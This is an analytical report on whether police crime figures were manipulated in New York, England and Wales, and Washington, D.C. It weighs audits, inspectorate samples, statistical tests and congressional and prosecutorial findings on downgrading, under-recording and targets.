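Smith and Purtell concluded in 2006 that the public could be reasonably confident in the NYPD's figures, though they did not observe any of the department's own audits. A state audit had reached the same conclusion in 2000. Its auditors planned to check 25 precincts but stopped after 17 because they had found no significant misreporting.

Between 1999 and 2005 the department's auditors re-examined 233,537 crime reports. They moved 4,608 to a more serious category and 972 to a less serious one. Smith and Purtell take this ratio of nearly five to one as a sign that the department was not trying to lower its figures. That seems fair as a judgement of the auditors, but it also means that the precincts' original mistakes had made crimes look less serious nearly five times as often as more serious. Part of the imbalance comes from the auditors' strictness, since they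 valued some stolen car parts at full replacement cost. The upward corrections amounted to only 2 per cent of the reports, but this count excludes crimes, such as robberies, for which nobody wrote a report.

Smith and Purtell also tested whether officers were undervaluing stolen goods to keep thefts below $1,000. If they were, grand larceny should have shrunk as a share of all larceny. The monthly share averaged 34.7 per cent from 1997 to 2004, with no lasting trend, and Smith and Purtell concluded that the data were inconsistent with downgrading.

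Smith and Purtell's own tables leave more room for doubt. Between 2000 and 2001, grand larcenies fell by 9.3 per cent while petit larcenies rose by 3.3 per cent, so grand larceny's share of the two combined dropped from 35.8 to 32.9 per cent. Undervaluing stolen property would produce this pattern, but a change in record-keeping might too, because the figures for 1997 to 2000 come from a different database. By 2004 the share had risen to 36.4 per cent, which Smith and Purtell associate with better quality control. If they are right, officers had previously been misclassifying some grand larcenies. The $1,000 threshold for grand larceny had also stayed the same since 1986 while prices rose, which might have been expected to increase the share.

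### How much of the fall survives

The NYPD has publicised a 79.67 per cent fall in index crime since 1990. Silverman and Eterno put the fall at 60 per cent by the start of 2002. If the 1990 level is set to 100, recorded index crime was about 40 at the end of 2001 and 20.3 by the early 2010s.

Now suppose that the police recorded these crimes fully in 1990 and 2001, but that by the early 2010s they were leaving out a share h of them, by downgrading them or not recording them at all. The true level at the end would be

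20.3 / (1 − h)

and the true falls would be as follows.

| Share left out by the early 2010s | Fall since 1990 | Fall since 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 49% |
| 10% | 77% | 44% |
| 20% | 75% | 36% |
| 30% | 71% | 27% |
| 50% | 59% | None |

These shares are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one. If the police were already leaving out some crimes in 1990, as the survey suggests, the distortion to the trend depends only on how much worse the practice became after that.

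The police could therefore have downgraded crimes even as crime really fell by a large amount. For the true fall since 1990 to be only 40 per cent, they would have to have been hiding two-thirds of all index crime by the end of the period. Deception on that scale should have been obvious in the independent counts of murders and stolen cars. The size of the fall since 2001 is less certain. Hiding one crime in five would make the true fall about a quarter smaller than the reported one. More retirees also reported pressure to downgrade in this period than in any other, and the early comparison with victim surveys could not test it.

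A single year's change is even easier to fake. If the share of crimes that the police leave out rises from 10 to 13.6 per cent, recorded crime falls by 4 per cent even though the number of crimes committed stays the same.

The Manhattan Institute (2014) later argued that crime data from 2014 supported the earlier figures. Kelly left at the end of 2013, and William Bratton, who had introduced Compstat, returned as commissioner. If Kelly's commanders had been hiding crimes and Bratton's were not, recorded crime should have jumped, but felonies fell by 4 per cent in 2014 and murders were heading for their lowest level since modern records began in 1956. The murder figure is good evidence that violence was still falling. The argument about felonies works only if officers began to record crimes more honestly under Bratton, which the Manhattan Institute assumes for the sake of argument but doesn't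 show.

### Compstat in other cities

Data from New York alone can't show whether Compstat causes manipulation, because many other things changed there at the same time. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) compares each of 47 large American police departments before and after it adopted Compstat or something similar, using data from 1990 to 2013 and adjusting for national changes from year to year.

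Eckhouse starts from a model in which an officer can idle, do work with a guaranteed result (such as a minor arrest), or pursue a long investigation that may fail. A supervisor who checks on him before the investigation is finished can't tell a stalled investigation from idleness and punishes both. Altering a report counts as guaranteed work because it improves the figures immediately.

Suppose the officer values idling at 10.5, the investigation at 10 and the guaranteed result at 8. The investigation has a 40 per cent chance of success, and he loses 10 if his supervisor checks and finds no result. Without checks, he would idle. If his supervisor checks one time in five, idling is worth 8.5 on average (10.5 minus a fifth of 10), the investigation 8.8 and the guaranteed result still 8, so he investigates. If the supervisor checks half the time, idling falls to 5.5 and the investigation to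 7, so he switches to the guaranteed result, even though he cares more about the investigation.

Eckhouse looked for manipulation in the share of rape reports that the police declared "unfounded", meaning that they had concluded no crime took place. After a city adopted Compstat, this share rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 6.8 per cent, an increase of more than a quarter. More careful record-keeping might have the same effect, so Eckhouse ran the same test on murder and car theft. She found no significant change in either, which makes a general improvement in record-keeping an unlikely explanation. Departments could still have changed how they handled rape reports in particular, for reasons unrelated to their crime figures.

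If the police declared two more rape reports in every hundred unfounded, recorded rape would fall by about 2 per cent. This matters a great deal to the women whose cases the police wrongly dismissed, but it would hardly show in a long-term trend. Eckhouse regards the figure as a lower bound, because a rape recorded as a trespass does not appear in the national data.

Eckhouse found no fall in recorded serious crime after cities adopted Compstat. Recorded crime should have fallen if Compstat had reduced crime, as its advocates expected, or had led to massive downgrading, so this is some evidence against both. However, the estimate has a margin of error of about 6,400 offences per city per year in either direction, so a moderate effect of either kind is still possible. In a 14-year study of small and medium-sized cities, Pasha, Kroll and Ash did find some reduction in crime with Compstat. But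 there were signs that crime in the adopting cities had already been following a different trend, so Compstat may not have been the cause.

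## How much reported crime did police in England and Wales leave out, and were targets the cause?

In the year to October 2013, police in England and Wales failed to record about 19 per cent of the crimes reported to them, including a third of violent offences and a quarter of sexual offences. Targets caused some of this, as a number of forces admitted, but nobody has measured how much. Officers also had several other reasons not to record crimes, and after 2007 outside auditors no longer checked regularly whether officers recorded them.

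### How the problem came to light

In July 2013 James Patrick, who had earlier been an intelligence analyst at another force, was analysing rape and other serious sexual offences for a Metropolitan Police team that prepared monthly figures for senior officers. He told the Public Administration Committee that November that about 80 per cent of the no-crimes he examined were wrong. He also thought that 70 per cent of the "crime-related incidents" should have been recorded as crimes. He applied these error rates to a year of data and estimated that the force was under-recording serious sexual offences by 22 to 25 per cent. Other analysts had told him of audits in which as many as 300 burglaries disappeared from the figures within a couple of weeks, after managers intervened.

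The committee heard this by chance, because Patrick lived in the constituency of its chairman, Bernard Jenkin, and had gone to see him about a disciplinary case. Jenkin said he was shocked, but criminologists were not. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Crime Statistics* says studies had shown for at least fifty years that recorded crime depends on how the police choose to define their work.

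In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, which regulates official figures, stopped designating police-recorded crime as a "National Statistic", its mark of quality. It cited accumulating evidence that the underlying data might not be reliable. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks households about their experience of crime, kept the designation.

The committee published its own report, *Caught red-handed*, in April. It found strong evidence of under-recording, particularly of sexual offences, and blamed lax compliance with the recording standard, according to UK Parliament's *Why we can’t rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014). It also said that numerical targets gave officers perverse incentives. Hansard's *Public Administration Select Committee* (2014) records that Jenkin went further when he presented the report to the House of Commons, calling targets the main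 reason for the misrecording.

By then Patrick was leaving the police and said his force had pushed him into resigning. The committee wanted the inspectorate to investigate how the force had treated him. The Home Office's *The Government Response to the Thirteenth Report* (2014) replied in July that inspectors had no power to investigate individual cases, though they would review how forces dealt with whistleblowers in general.

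The government also refused to make the Home Office responsible for the integrity of the data, because its staff would have to validate 900,000 crime records every quarter. It said that chief constables were responsible, and that elected police and crime commissioners should hold them to account. But the public judges both by the same crime figures, so neither has much to gain from finding unrecorded crimes.

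### What the inspectors counted

In June 2013, the Home Secretary asked HMIC, the police inspectorate, to examine crime recording in every force. HMIC published the final results in November 2014.

Each of the 43 forces gave HMIC a list of the incidents it had logged from November 2012 to October 2013. HMIC chose a past year so that officers could not improve their recording for the inspection. Its auditors picked incidents at random from each month, selecting them by the label a call-handler had given when opening the record. They listened to the calls, decided which crimes the police should have recorded, and then checked whether the police had done so.

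Robbery and sexual offences each make up about 2 per cent of recorded crime, so a simple random sample would have contained very few of them. HMIC sampled more of them and then weighted the results to restore the true proportions. Forces could dispute the auditors' decisions, but HMIC made the final decision in consultation with the national crime registrar.

The auditors looked at 10,267 reports. The national estimate uses the 7,996 that came through control rooms or crime-recording centres, where police keep records that can be checked. The auditors found 6,880 crimes in these reports, and the police had recorded 5,705 of them, or 83 per cent. After weighting, the estimate is 81 per cent, plus or minus two percentage points.

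If the police record 81 of every 100 reported crimes, they leave out 19 for every 81 they record. HMIC applied this ratio to the recorded total and concluded that the police were failing to record over 800,000 reported crimes a year. The margin of error implies a range of roughly 700,000 to 900,000.

The police were much worse at recording some crimes than others. The last column of the table shows how much the recorded figure would rise if they recorded every reported crime.

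| | Share of reported crimes recorded | Rise in the figure with full recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burglary | 89% | 12% |
| Criminal damage | 86% | 16% |
| Sexual offences | 74% | 35% |
| Violence | 67% | 49% |
| All crime except fraud | 81% | 23% |

The margins for particular types of crime are wider, at up to four points. HMIC also checked 316 reports of rape and found that the police had failed to record 37 of them, but this sample was small and not designed to be representative.

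The true shortfall was probably somewhat larger than 19 per cent, because that estimate left out the roughly 8 per cent of recorded crime that arrives by other routes, such as referrals to specialist units or conversations with officers on the street. HMIC examined some of the separate computer systems that specialist units used and found 912 crimes, of which the police had recorded only 500. Inspectors also found reports of sexual offences and violence against children and vulnerable adults in the e-mail accounts of public protection units, where officers had overlooked them completely.

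Police sometimes make no record at all of a reported crime. An HMIC inspector was beside the clerk at a police station's front counter when a woman reported the theft of her handbag, £40 and a mobile phone. The clerk told her he would not record a crime unless she could give him the phone's serial number. There was no such rule, and he ignored the theft of the bag and the money. HMIC would not have known about her report if the inspector hadn't been there.

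Police seem to have rarely recorded incidents as crimes when they were not, an error that would reduce the shortfall. The audit did not look for such cases, but in earlier work HMIC had found none among almost 3,000 incidents from eight forces.

West Midlands Police had recorded 328 of the 332 crimes that auditors found in its incident logs, while Hampshire had recorded 67 of 112. HMIC warned against ranking individual forces, because its samples were too small to measure each one precisely, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large. Both forces worked under the same rules, so much of the under-recording must have depended on each force's own practices.

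### Cancelled and misclassified crimes

HMIC separately reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel, or "no-crime", a recorded offence of violence, robbery or rape, and found that 664 of them (20 per cent) were wrong. The error rate was similar for all three offences.

| | No-crime decisions reviewed | Wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence | 1,362 | 256 | 19% |
| Robbery | 807 | 188 | 23% |
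| Rape | 1,077 | 220 | 20% |

In one case, a 13-year-old said that an 18-year-old had raped her. She was unclear about some details, and a full investigation found no witnesses or proof. The officers appear not to have believed her, and they cancelled the record. The rules required them to keep it, because they had found nothing to show that the rape had not happened. In another case, officers decided that a woman must have consented because she had taken off some of her own clothes. Their force crime registrar, who should have corrected them, agreed.

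The best forces left these decisions to a few experts who were independent of the investigation. In the worst, the people who made them were neither independent nor well informed. Staffordshire got all 88 of the decisions in its sample right, while Hampshire got 49 of its 88 wrong.

Wrong no-crime decisions matter a great deal to the victims, but they add little to the national shortfall. Police no-crimed 3.1 per cent of the crimes they recorded. If a fifth of those decisions were wrong, the wrong ones removed about 0.6 per cent of recorded crime. For rape, police no-crimed 7.3 per cent, so at the same error rate wrong decisions removed about 1.5 per cent of recorded rapes. Far more crimes went missing because police never recorded them.

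James Patrick estimated that London police were under-recording serious sexual offences by 22 to 25 per cent, which is close to HMIC's national figure of 26 per cent. But he thought that 80 per cent of no-crimes were wrong, and HMIC found errors in only 21 of the 90 it reviewed from his force, or 23 per cent. His sample covered sexual offences, while HMIC's also included robbery and violence. He was relying on his own professional opinion, with nobody to dispute his decisions. His 80 per cent is probably too high for the force as a whole.

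The forces that no-crimed the most did not always make the most mistakes. Hansard records that Jenkin named Cleveland, Surrey and Lincolnshire in the Commons as forces that no-crimed far more rapes than average. In HMIC's small samples, 45 per cent of Cleveland's no-crimes and a third of Surrey's were wrong, but Lincolnshire's error rate was 20 per cent, the same as the national rate.

The inspectors found little downgrading. Police had put 96 per cent of the crimes they recorded under the right heading, either at once or after a correction. The main problem in England and Wales was that police left crimes out altogether, whereas in New York most of the complaints were about felonies that officers had downgraded to misdemeanours.

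HMIC's overall error rate of 4 per cent could still hide a lot of downgrading in a small category. Of every 1,000 recorded crimes, about 20 are robberies and 40 are under the wrong heading. If five of those 40 were really robberies, the true number would be 25, and the police would be understating robbery by a fifth. In one of HMIC's examples, attackers punched and kicked a young woman and took her new trainers and house keys. The first officer recorded a robbery. A second officer decided that her shoes had probably fallen off, and changed the record to an assault.

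### The case against targets

Some of the evidence that targets distorted the figures is direct. HMIC found that an assistant chief constable, whose force had a target to reduce burglaries, robberies and similar crimes, had e-mailed all his staff to say that the numbers were too high. He told officers to investigate reports of these crimes before recording them, although the rules required them to record first. Some officers took this to mean that they only had to record what they thought strictly necessary. In another force, middle managers and supervisors were competing with one another over their crime figures, and officers felt a subtle pressure to stay within the targets.

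HMIC also ran an online survey for police officers and staff. Of more than 17,000 people who replied, over 8,600 said they made decisions about recording crime. About a fifth of these said they had come under pressure in the previous six months not to record a crime. They most often blamed their immediate supervisors or senior managers, and then their workload. But taking part was voluntary, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and the response varied from 0.3 per cent of the workforce in one force to 36 per cent in another. Like the survey of retired New York officers, this one doesn't show what share of crimes went unrecorded.

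Inspectors wrote to 20 of the committee's witnesses who seemed to have direct knowledge of improper pressure and asked for proof. Two replied, and neither could substantiate his allegations. A former Metropolitan Police officer who had made elaborate claims couldn't substantiate them either. On their visits, the inspectors found problems in five of the 43 forces: a clear instruction to investigate first in one, concerns about local pressure in two and suspicious working practices in two more. Many other forces acknowledged that such pressure had existed in the recent past.

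It isn't surprising that inspectors found few documents, since supervisors who want fewer recorded robberies can say so aloud, as they did in Brooklyn, and officers who complied have little reason to come forward. HMIC also admitted that it had once strongly promoted the target culture. That might have made it slower to blame targets, but its report is harsh about the police in almost every other respect.

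### What went wrong in individual cases

HMIC reviewed 1,159 crimes that police had logged as incidents but never recorded as crimes. It attributed about half of these failures to inadequate supervision and 21 per cent to insufficient knowledge of the rules. It attributed most of the rest to what it called disengagement, in which the officer or the victim had given up, perhaps after missed appointments or unreturned calls. This group also included cases where the police had wrongly disbelieved the victim, which made up 6 or 7 per cent of all the failures.

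Ignorance of the rules was widespread. Frontline staff in 34 of the 43 forces received no basic training in crime recording, and eight forces did not even train their specialist recording staff. In one case, a woman heard someone scraping at the lock of her patio door at night, turned on the light and heard him run away. Officers told her they couldn't record an attempted burglary because they didn't know what he had intended, but intent matters only when the police decide whether to charge someone. In another case, social services reported that a father had bruised his seven-year-old son by hitting him with a wooden spoon. The police recorded no crime, although the rules required them to accept a report from someone acting for the victim.

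"Inadequate supervision" explains much less, because a supervisor's failure to catch a mistake doesn't explain why the officer made it. This group includes many cases that police closed with a poor explanation or none. In one, a man on a motorbike tried to snatch a woman's phone and hit her head quite hard, and police closed the incident without saying why they had not recorded an attempted robbery. An officer trying to meet a robbery target might leave that record, but so might a tired officer at the end of a shift. HMIC therefore couldn't rule out targets as a cause by finding that supervision was poor.

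The near-absence of over-recording doesn't show that targets were the cause either. It suggests that something led officers to record too few crimes, because if they had simply been careless, they should sometimes have recorded crimes that had not happened. But officers would record too few crimes whether they wanted to meet a target, wanted to avoid paperwork or mistakenly thought they needed proof.

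### How much of the shortfall came from targets?

The pattern of under-recording suggests that targets were not the main cause. If they had been, police should have been worst at recording the crimes that had targets. Burglary and robbery were typical target crimes, yet police recorded burglary better than any other crime in the table, and HMIC found that they recorded robbery clearly better than violence or sexual offences. Violence made up about 17 per cent of recorded crime but, on HMIC's figures, more than a third of the crimes police left out. Jenkin himself told the Commons that no force set a target for rape.

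Jenkin argued in reply that generations of officers had learned to make the figures look better, and carried on doing so even for crimes without targets. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any under-recording could then be attributed to some past target. The comparison between crimes is also imperfect, because a burglary usually leaves a broken lock and an insurance claim, which make it harder to ignore than a punch outside a pub. Some forces may also have had targets for violence.

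The timing of changes in recording is a better test of whether targets were the cause. HMIC compared the number of crimes police recorded with the number that victims in the national survey said they had reported to them. Until 1999 the police recorded about 50 to 60 per cent of these crimes. The figure rose above 90 per cent by 2004, fell to about 70 per cent by 2012/13, and then recovered to 81 per cent in 2013/14.

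The government introduced national targets for reducing crime at about the same time as the National Crime Recording Standard, in 2002, so the police recorded crime best while national targets were in force. The new standard also gave them less discretion, and the Audit Commission, an outside body, checked their work until 2007. The Home Secretary abolished the national targets in 2010, but recording remained poor for at least two more years. It improved sharply in 2013/14, when the police knew that inspectors and Parliament were examining their records.

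This suggests that regular audits can keep crime recording accurate even when the police have targets, and that removing national targets is not enough to make recording accurate again. Targets may still have contributed, because many forces and managers kept setting their own after 2010. Force crime registrars told HMIC that some middle managers still set targets for themselves, often to limit the number of crimes recorded. Full Fact's *Police crime figures* notes that the committee criticised both the targets and the end of the audits. The two explanations are compatible, since targets give officers a reason to leave crimes out and the omissions go unnoticed without audits.

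No one can say what percentage of the shortfall targets caused. HMIC did not estimate it and said in its interim report that measuring improper behaviour was beyond the scope of its work. Police were worst at recording violent and sexual offences, and few frontline staff knew the rules, so targets in force at the time probably did not account for most of the missing crimes. Habits left over from earlier targets may have accounted for many more, but no available figure separates those habits from ordinary reluctance to do paperwork.

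The committee wanted police and crime commissioners to drop all targets, but the Police Foundation's *How should we use police targets?* argued that a small number could still improve performance if the police used them carefully. According to *Review Targets 2015* (2015), many forces had by then gradually abandoned targets because the problems with gaming were well documented.

### What better recording does to the figures

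The changes in recording were large enough to create trends by themselves. If victims report the same number of crimes every year, a force that goes from recording 90 per cent of them to 70 per cent will show a 22 per cent fall in recorded crime. If it then improves to 81 per cent, its chief constable will have to explain a 16 per cent rise.

England and Wales went through roughly these changes between 2004 and 2014. Although crime did fall, the police figures therefore exaggerated the fall over most of that decade. The Home Office pointed out that the Crime Survey showed crime 60 per cent below its mid-1990s peak. Hospital admissions for assault were also falling. Jenkin accepted that crime had fallen, and told the Commons that ministers were entitled to rely on the survey.

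The government warned that recorded crime might rise once forces acted on HMIC's findings, and said that people should welcome this if better recording was the reason. Kent's commissioner had already asked HMIC to inspect the force in 2013, and the inspectors found that it was failing to record about one crime in ten. According to Hansard, Jenkin said that recorded crime in Kent then increased immediately. Across the country, recorded violence could rise the most. As the table above shows, recording every reported violent crime would raise the figure by about half, without any increase in violence itself.

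HMIC also recommended that the Home Office change the Counting Rules. It wanted to abolish the 72 hours that officers had to decide whether to record a crime, always count reports from doctors, teachers and social workers as made on the victim's behalf, and allow only a force's crime registrar to no-crime a rape. Each change would tend to add crimes to the record or keep them there, so the figures from before and after it would not measure the same thing.

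Police can also record too many crimes. South Wales Police let its call-handlers decide whether to record a crime, so that it could record crimes as early as possible. At first they recorded some incidents that turned out not to be crimes. Officers later had to cancel, or "no-crime", as many as 28 per cent of the reports of violence with injury that call-handlers had classified between 15 and 30 minutes after the call. The force noticed because it was monitoring the cancellations, and it gave the staff more training. By the time of HMIC's report, call-handlers were recording 45 per cent of all crimes within half an hour of the victim's call, and the force had overcome most of the early problems.

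The Office for National Statistics planned to meet the regulator's technical requirements by spring 2015 and then apply to have the quality mark restored. Recorded crime rose over the four years to March 2018, but HMIC's 19 per cent figure can't be used to work out how much of that rise came from better recording. The figure covers only the year to October 2013, so it isn't a sound basis for correcting today's figures.

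## What do two cases in Washington, D.C., show about offences left out of the published count?

Police in Washington, D.C., can record a crime and still leave it out of the figures that most people see, because those figures cover only certain offences. Around 1970, a theft counted as serious crime only if it involved $50 or more. There is good evidence that officers moved thefts below the $50 threshold in 1970. Today the police department publishes a daily count of nine kinds of offence, which leaves out some violent felonies. In the recent case, prosecutors say they found many misclassified reports, but nobody has published an estimate of how far these lowered the count.

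### Thefts recorded at $49

In *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, Seidman and Couzens (1974) studied Washington's crime figures after Richard Nixon proposed making the city, where the federal government had more authority than in any other, a model for law enforcement. Congress authorised a larger police force, which grew from 2,958 officers in mid-1968 to 5,100 by September 1970. Jerry Wilson became chief in August 1969 and reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime. He later said that he would probably have lost his job if crime had not fallen. Index crime, which had been rising for several years, fell from 62,229 offences in 1969 to 59,311 in 1970.

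Patrick Collins, a reporter for the Washington Daily News, found several theft reports in which the police had put the loss at roughly $49. In some of these cases, an insurer had paid the victim several hundred dollars more. The police replied that stolen property is hard to value and that officers had always made mistakes. Seidman and Couzens realised they could test whether the mistakes had become more common under Wilson.

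Their test, like Smith and Purtell's later one in New York, compared thefts above and below a price line, in this case $50. The monthly numbers in the two groups should normally rise and fall together, and in other large cities inflation was raising the share above $50. Washington followed this pattern until 1969. In 1970 its share above $50 dropped sharply, and the two monthly series, which had moved roughly in parallel since 1962, stopped doing so.

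After adjusting for the seasons, they fitted one straight line to the months up to August 1969 and another to the months after it:

before: small thefts = 422 + 1.24 × large thefts

after: small thefts = 1,584 + 0.31 × large thefts

Before Wilson took over, the number of large thefts accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the number of small ones, and afterwards for less than 9 per cent. A Chow test, which checks whether two lines fit the data much better than one, gave a decisive result in favour of two. The test assumes that each month's deviation from the line is independent of the last, but these deviations weren't, so the result is probably less conclusive than it looks. Seidman and Couzens acknowledged this problem, but the break was also obvious on their graphs.

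Their equations allow a rough estimate that they did not make themselves. Large thefts averaged 785 a month in 1970, for which the second equation predicts about 1,825 small ones. Suppose that officers were pushing x thefts a month below the line, and that the old relationship would hold if those thefts were back where they belonged. Then

1,825 − x = 422 + 1.24 × (785 + x)

and x is about 190 a month, or 2,300 a year. Recorded thefts of $50 or more fell by 2,094 between 1969 and 1970, so undervaluing could explain that whole fall. It could also explain most of the improvement in the headline figure, because these thefts made up 72 per cent of the net fall in index crime. The estimate is probably on the high side, since it blames downgrading for the entire change.

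The police had another explanation for the apparent increase in small thefts. Station houses used to enter many petty thefts, especially those of $5 or less, in a separate complaint book along with dog bites. Wilson ordered an end to the books in November 1969, so these thefts began to appear in the central records. When Seidman and Couzens subtracted thefts under $5, the remaining thefts, of between $5 and $50, showed almost the same break, though perhaps a little later. The books could still explain part of the break if they had also contained thefts of more than $5.

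The accounting firm Ernst & Ernst then audited the figures at the police department's request. It re-estimated the values in 440 reports of thefts that the police had valued at between $35 and $65. Of the 74 errors it found, 64 made the theft look less serious and only nine made it look more serious. Random mistakes would be more evenly split. But the audit began with reports from July 1969, so it included almost none from before Wilson's appointment for comparison. The auditors doubted that officers would downgrade many crimes, because a victim might later ask for a copy of the report.

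The evidence on other crimes is weaker. Burglaries fell along with large thefts, and Seidman and Couzens inferred that officers were downgrading burglaries too, but a real fall in property crime would produce the same pattern. Their test could not show whether officers were downgrading robberies. Some of the later fall in crime was probably real. Car thefts in the first half of 1971 were down by a fifth on the year before, and officers can't remove a car theft from the index by undervaluing the car.

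They also looked at 29 other cities and found a similar break in the theft figures of six, including Baltimore. The remaining cities may also have manipulated their figures. No break would appear if a police force had always undervalued stolen goods, or if it left out large and small thefts alike.

### The nine categories

The department's current count, which its commanders call the Daily Crime Report, covers nine categories of felony, including robbery, burglary and assault with a dangerous weapon. The police also send the FBI monthly data that covers dozens more categories and lists up to ten offences per incident instead of only the most serious, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). The two sets define offences differently. For example, an attack with pepper spray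 may be a simple assault under the city's law, but the FBI counts it as an aggravated assault.

In recent years the city council has created several offences to fill gaps between serious and minor ones. Two of these, endangerment with a firearm and felony assault, do not appear in the daily count. Endangerment with a firearm covers recklessly firing a gun without hitting anybody, and felony assault covers beatings that cause significant injuries but fall short of aggravated assault.

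Complaints about the figures predate the current dispute. Common Dreams reported that a police sergeant, Charlotte Djossou, sued in 2020, alleging that senior officials routinely misclassified serious crimes. In May 2025 the department put Michael Pulliam, the commander of one of its seven districts, on leave over allegations that he had altered crime reports. Pulliam denied wrongdoing, according to Neavling.

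The matter became national news that August, when President Trump took control of the city's police. He said violent crime was getting worse, although the police figures showed it falling. The Republican-controlled House Oversight Committee and the US Attorney's Office, led by Trump appointee Jeanine Pirro, began investigating whether the figures were false. The answer mattered to both parties because the figures were the main evidence against Trump's reason for intervening.

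The House Oversight Committee's staff interviewed seven serving district commanders and the suspended one. Their interim report, *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), published on 14 December, accuses the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressing commanders to use intermediate offences so that fewer crimes would appear in the public count. Commanders had to tell their superiors about such crimes before anyone classified them. One commander said that leaders were more upset by a rise in the published crimes than by a rise in other crimes.

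The clearest example comes from a witness the report calls Commander A, who reported an assault with a dangerous weapon after a shooting that injured nobody. The patrol chief consulted a more senior officer, then called back and said it sounded like endangerment with a firearm. Commander A asked whether that was a question or an order. The chief replied, "You have an endangerment with a firearm."

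### A defensible heading

The senior officer may have been right about the law. Assault with a dangerous weapon generally requires that the gunman tried to hurt or frighten somebody, while endangerment requires only that he fired recklessly. If officers find bullet casings on an empty street, they may not know whether he was aiming at anyone, so endangerment is a reasonable choice. It may also be easier to prove in court. The committee's majority accepts that intermediate offences can be useful to prosecutors.

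But the heading also determines whether the shooting appears in the daily count. If senior officers classify every doubtful case as endangerment, the published number of assaults will be too low. Police might later learn that the gunman was chasing a rival, but the record will show this only if someone changes it.

A new offence can lower the published figure even if senior officers put no pressure on their staff. Suppose the police used to record 100 shootings a year that hurt no one, 40 of them as assault with a dangerous weapon and 60 as unlawful discharge of a gun, a lesser offence outside the count. If they now record all 100 as endangerment, which is also outside the count, the published figure falls by 40, although 60 of the gunmen face a more serious charge than before. One commander told the committee that most endangerment cases would previously have been unlawful discharges. If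 so, the new offence removed few cases from the count, but no one has published the numbers.

Another witness, Commander B, described a case that is harder to defend, in which a resident came home to find the door open and the television missing from the wall. Officers recorded an unlawful entry and a theft. Commander B accepted that this was technically accurate, but said it should have been recorded as a burglary. An intruder who leaves with a television probably came in to steal something. The daily count includes thefts, so the incident would still have been included in the total, but there would have been one fewer burglary.

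### What the commanders said

Smith held crime briefings in person twice a week and by video on three other days. Commanders said she humiliated them in front of colleagues when crime rose, and several thought they could lose their posts over bad figures. After about 13 robberies in one night or day, Commander E had to go first and explain how this could have happened, and recalled feeling like the robber.

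Smith had announced her resignation six days before the report appeared. She denied ever authorising or supporting the manipulation of crime figures (Newsday, 2025). Mayor Muriel Bowser objected that the committee had interviewed neither Smith nor any assistant chief, and that two of the eight commanders had supplied 20 of the 22 long quotations about Smith's management. The quoted accounts of downgrading also come from only two witnesses, Commanders A and B.

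The committee's minority staff replied on 19 December with *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2025), which quotes other commanders from the same interviews. Commander D reported no pressure to choose lesser headings, and Commander F denied any indirect pressure to use the intermediate offences. Commander C pointed out that felony assault had never involved dangerous weapons, so it could not have taken cases away from assault with a dangerous weapon. Several said they needed accurate figures themselves, and Commander B said hiding crimes would lead the chief to move officers out of the district. The risk of losing officers gives a commander a good reason to be honest, but a weaker one if he expects to lose his job over a bad week's figures.

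These accounts are mostly compatible. Commander A could have received an order that Commander F, in a different district, never did. Commander D reported no pressure over headings but also said that commanders feared a transfer if their numbers rose. Both parties overstate what the commanders said. The Democrats say that the commanders as a group did not support the claim of intentional downgrading, although Commander A did, and the Republicans present the claim as the commanders' common testimony. The Republicans had not released the transcripts when the Democrats replied, so outsiders could not check either side's quotations in context.

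All eight commanders, including Commander A, agreed that crime had fallen since 2023, and other evidence supports them. The Metropolitan Police Department's *MPD Statement on Public Safety in the District of Columbia* reported a 35 per cent fall in violent crime in 2024, and homicides, which are much harder to relabel, fell by 32 per cent. Bowser cited hospital data showing that firearm injuries fell by 33 per cent in the first ten months of 2025, compared with the same months of 2024. Downgrading may have exaggerated the fall in crime, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

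### What the prosecutors found

Pirro's office reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. She announced on 15 December that police had misclassified a "significant number" of reports, which made crime appear lower than it was. She did not bring charges, saying the conduct did not amount to a crime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*. The House committee found no grounds for criminal charges either.

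According to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' account of a leaked draft of the prosecutors' memorandum, the prosecutors found only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. They also found ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified that way. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that police were recording large numbers of armed assaults as endangerment, particularly since the prosecutors' office had no obvious wish to clear the police. But the final memorandum could differ from the draft, and the error rate can't be calculated without knowing how many endangerment cases the prosecutors read. The two numbers also don't cover burglary or theft, where there may have been many more errors.

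Pirro also argued that Trump had reduced crime by more than people thought, because it had been higher than reported. This follows only if the police recorded crime more accurately after he intervened, since a constant bias doesn't change the trend. Smith continued to run the department until the end of the year, and nobody has shown that its recording improved in August.

### The internal inquiries

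The department's internal affairs investigators had finished their own inquiry by April 2026. On 28 April James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the interim police chief, Jeffery Carroll, that the investigators had substantiated claims against people in leadership positions, and demanded the documents by 12 May. The letter does not describe the claims (House Oversight Committee, 2026). In May Carroll announced that 13 officers were on leave in connection with the inquiry. By late July, 11 were still on leave and two had left the force, according to AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a systemic breakdown of internal controls* (2026).

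Bowser had meanwhile asked the city's inspector general to investigate. His office examined the department's controls from 2015 to 2025 and reported on 28 July that they had broken down for a prolonged period. Until about 2013, a Staff Review Unit outside the patrol chain of command checked whether the heading on each report matched the officer's account. It could send reports back, and one of its staff had the final say in disputes. The department closed the unit and never replaced it.

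The records system made it easy to change a report unnoticed. An authorised user could alter the heading on an approved report without a second approval, and the system did not notify the officer who wrote it. The system logged these edits, but no unit routinely read the log. In August 2025 a supervisor thought that three calls were about one event and asked for them to be put under a single case number. The calls were about three separate burglaries, and the police recorded them correctly only because a dispatcher asked a question.

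The inspectors did not indicate that anyone had committed fraud, but they had not set out to test the accuracy of past figures or of individual reports. They showed that someone could have changed a heading unnoticed, but not how often anyone did.

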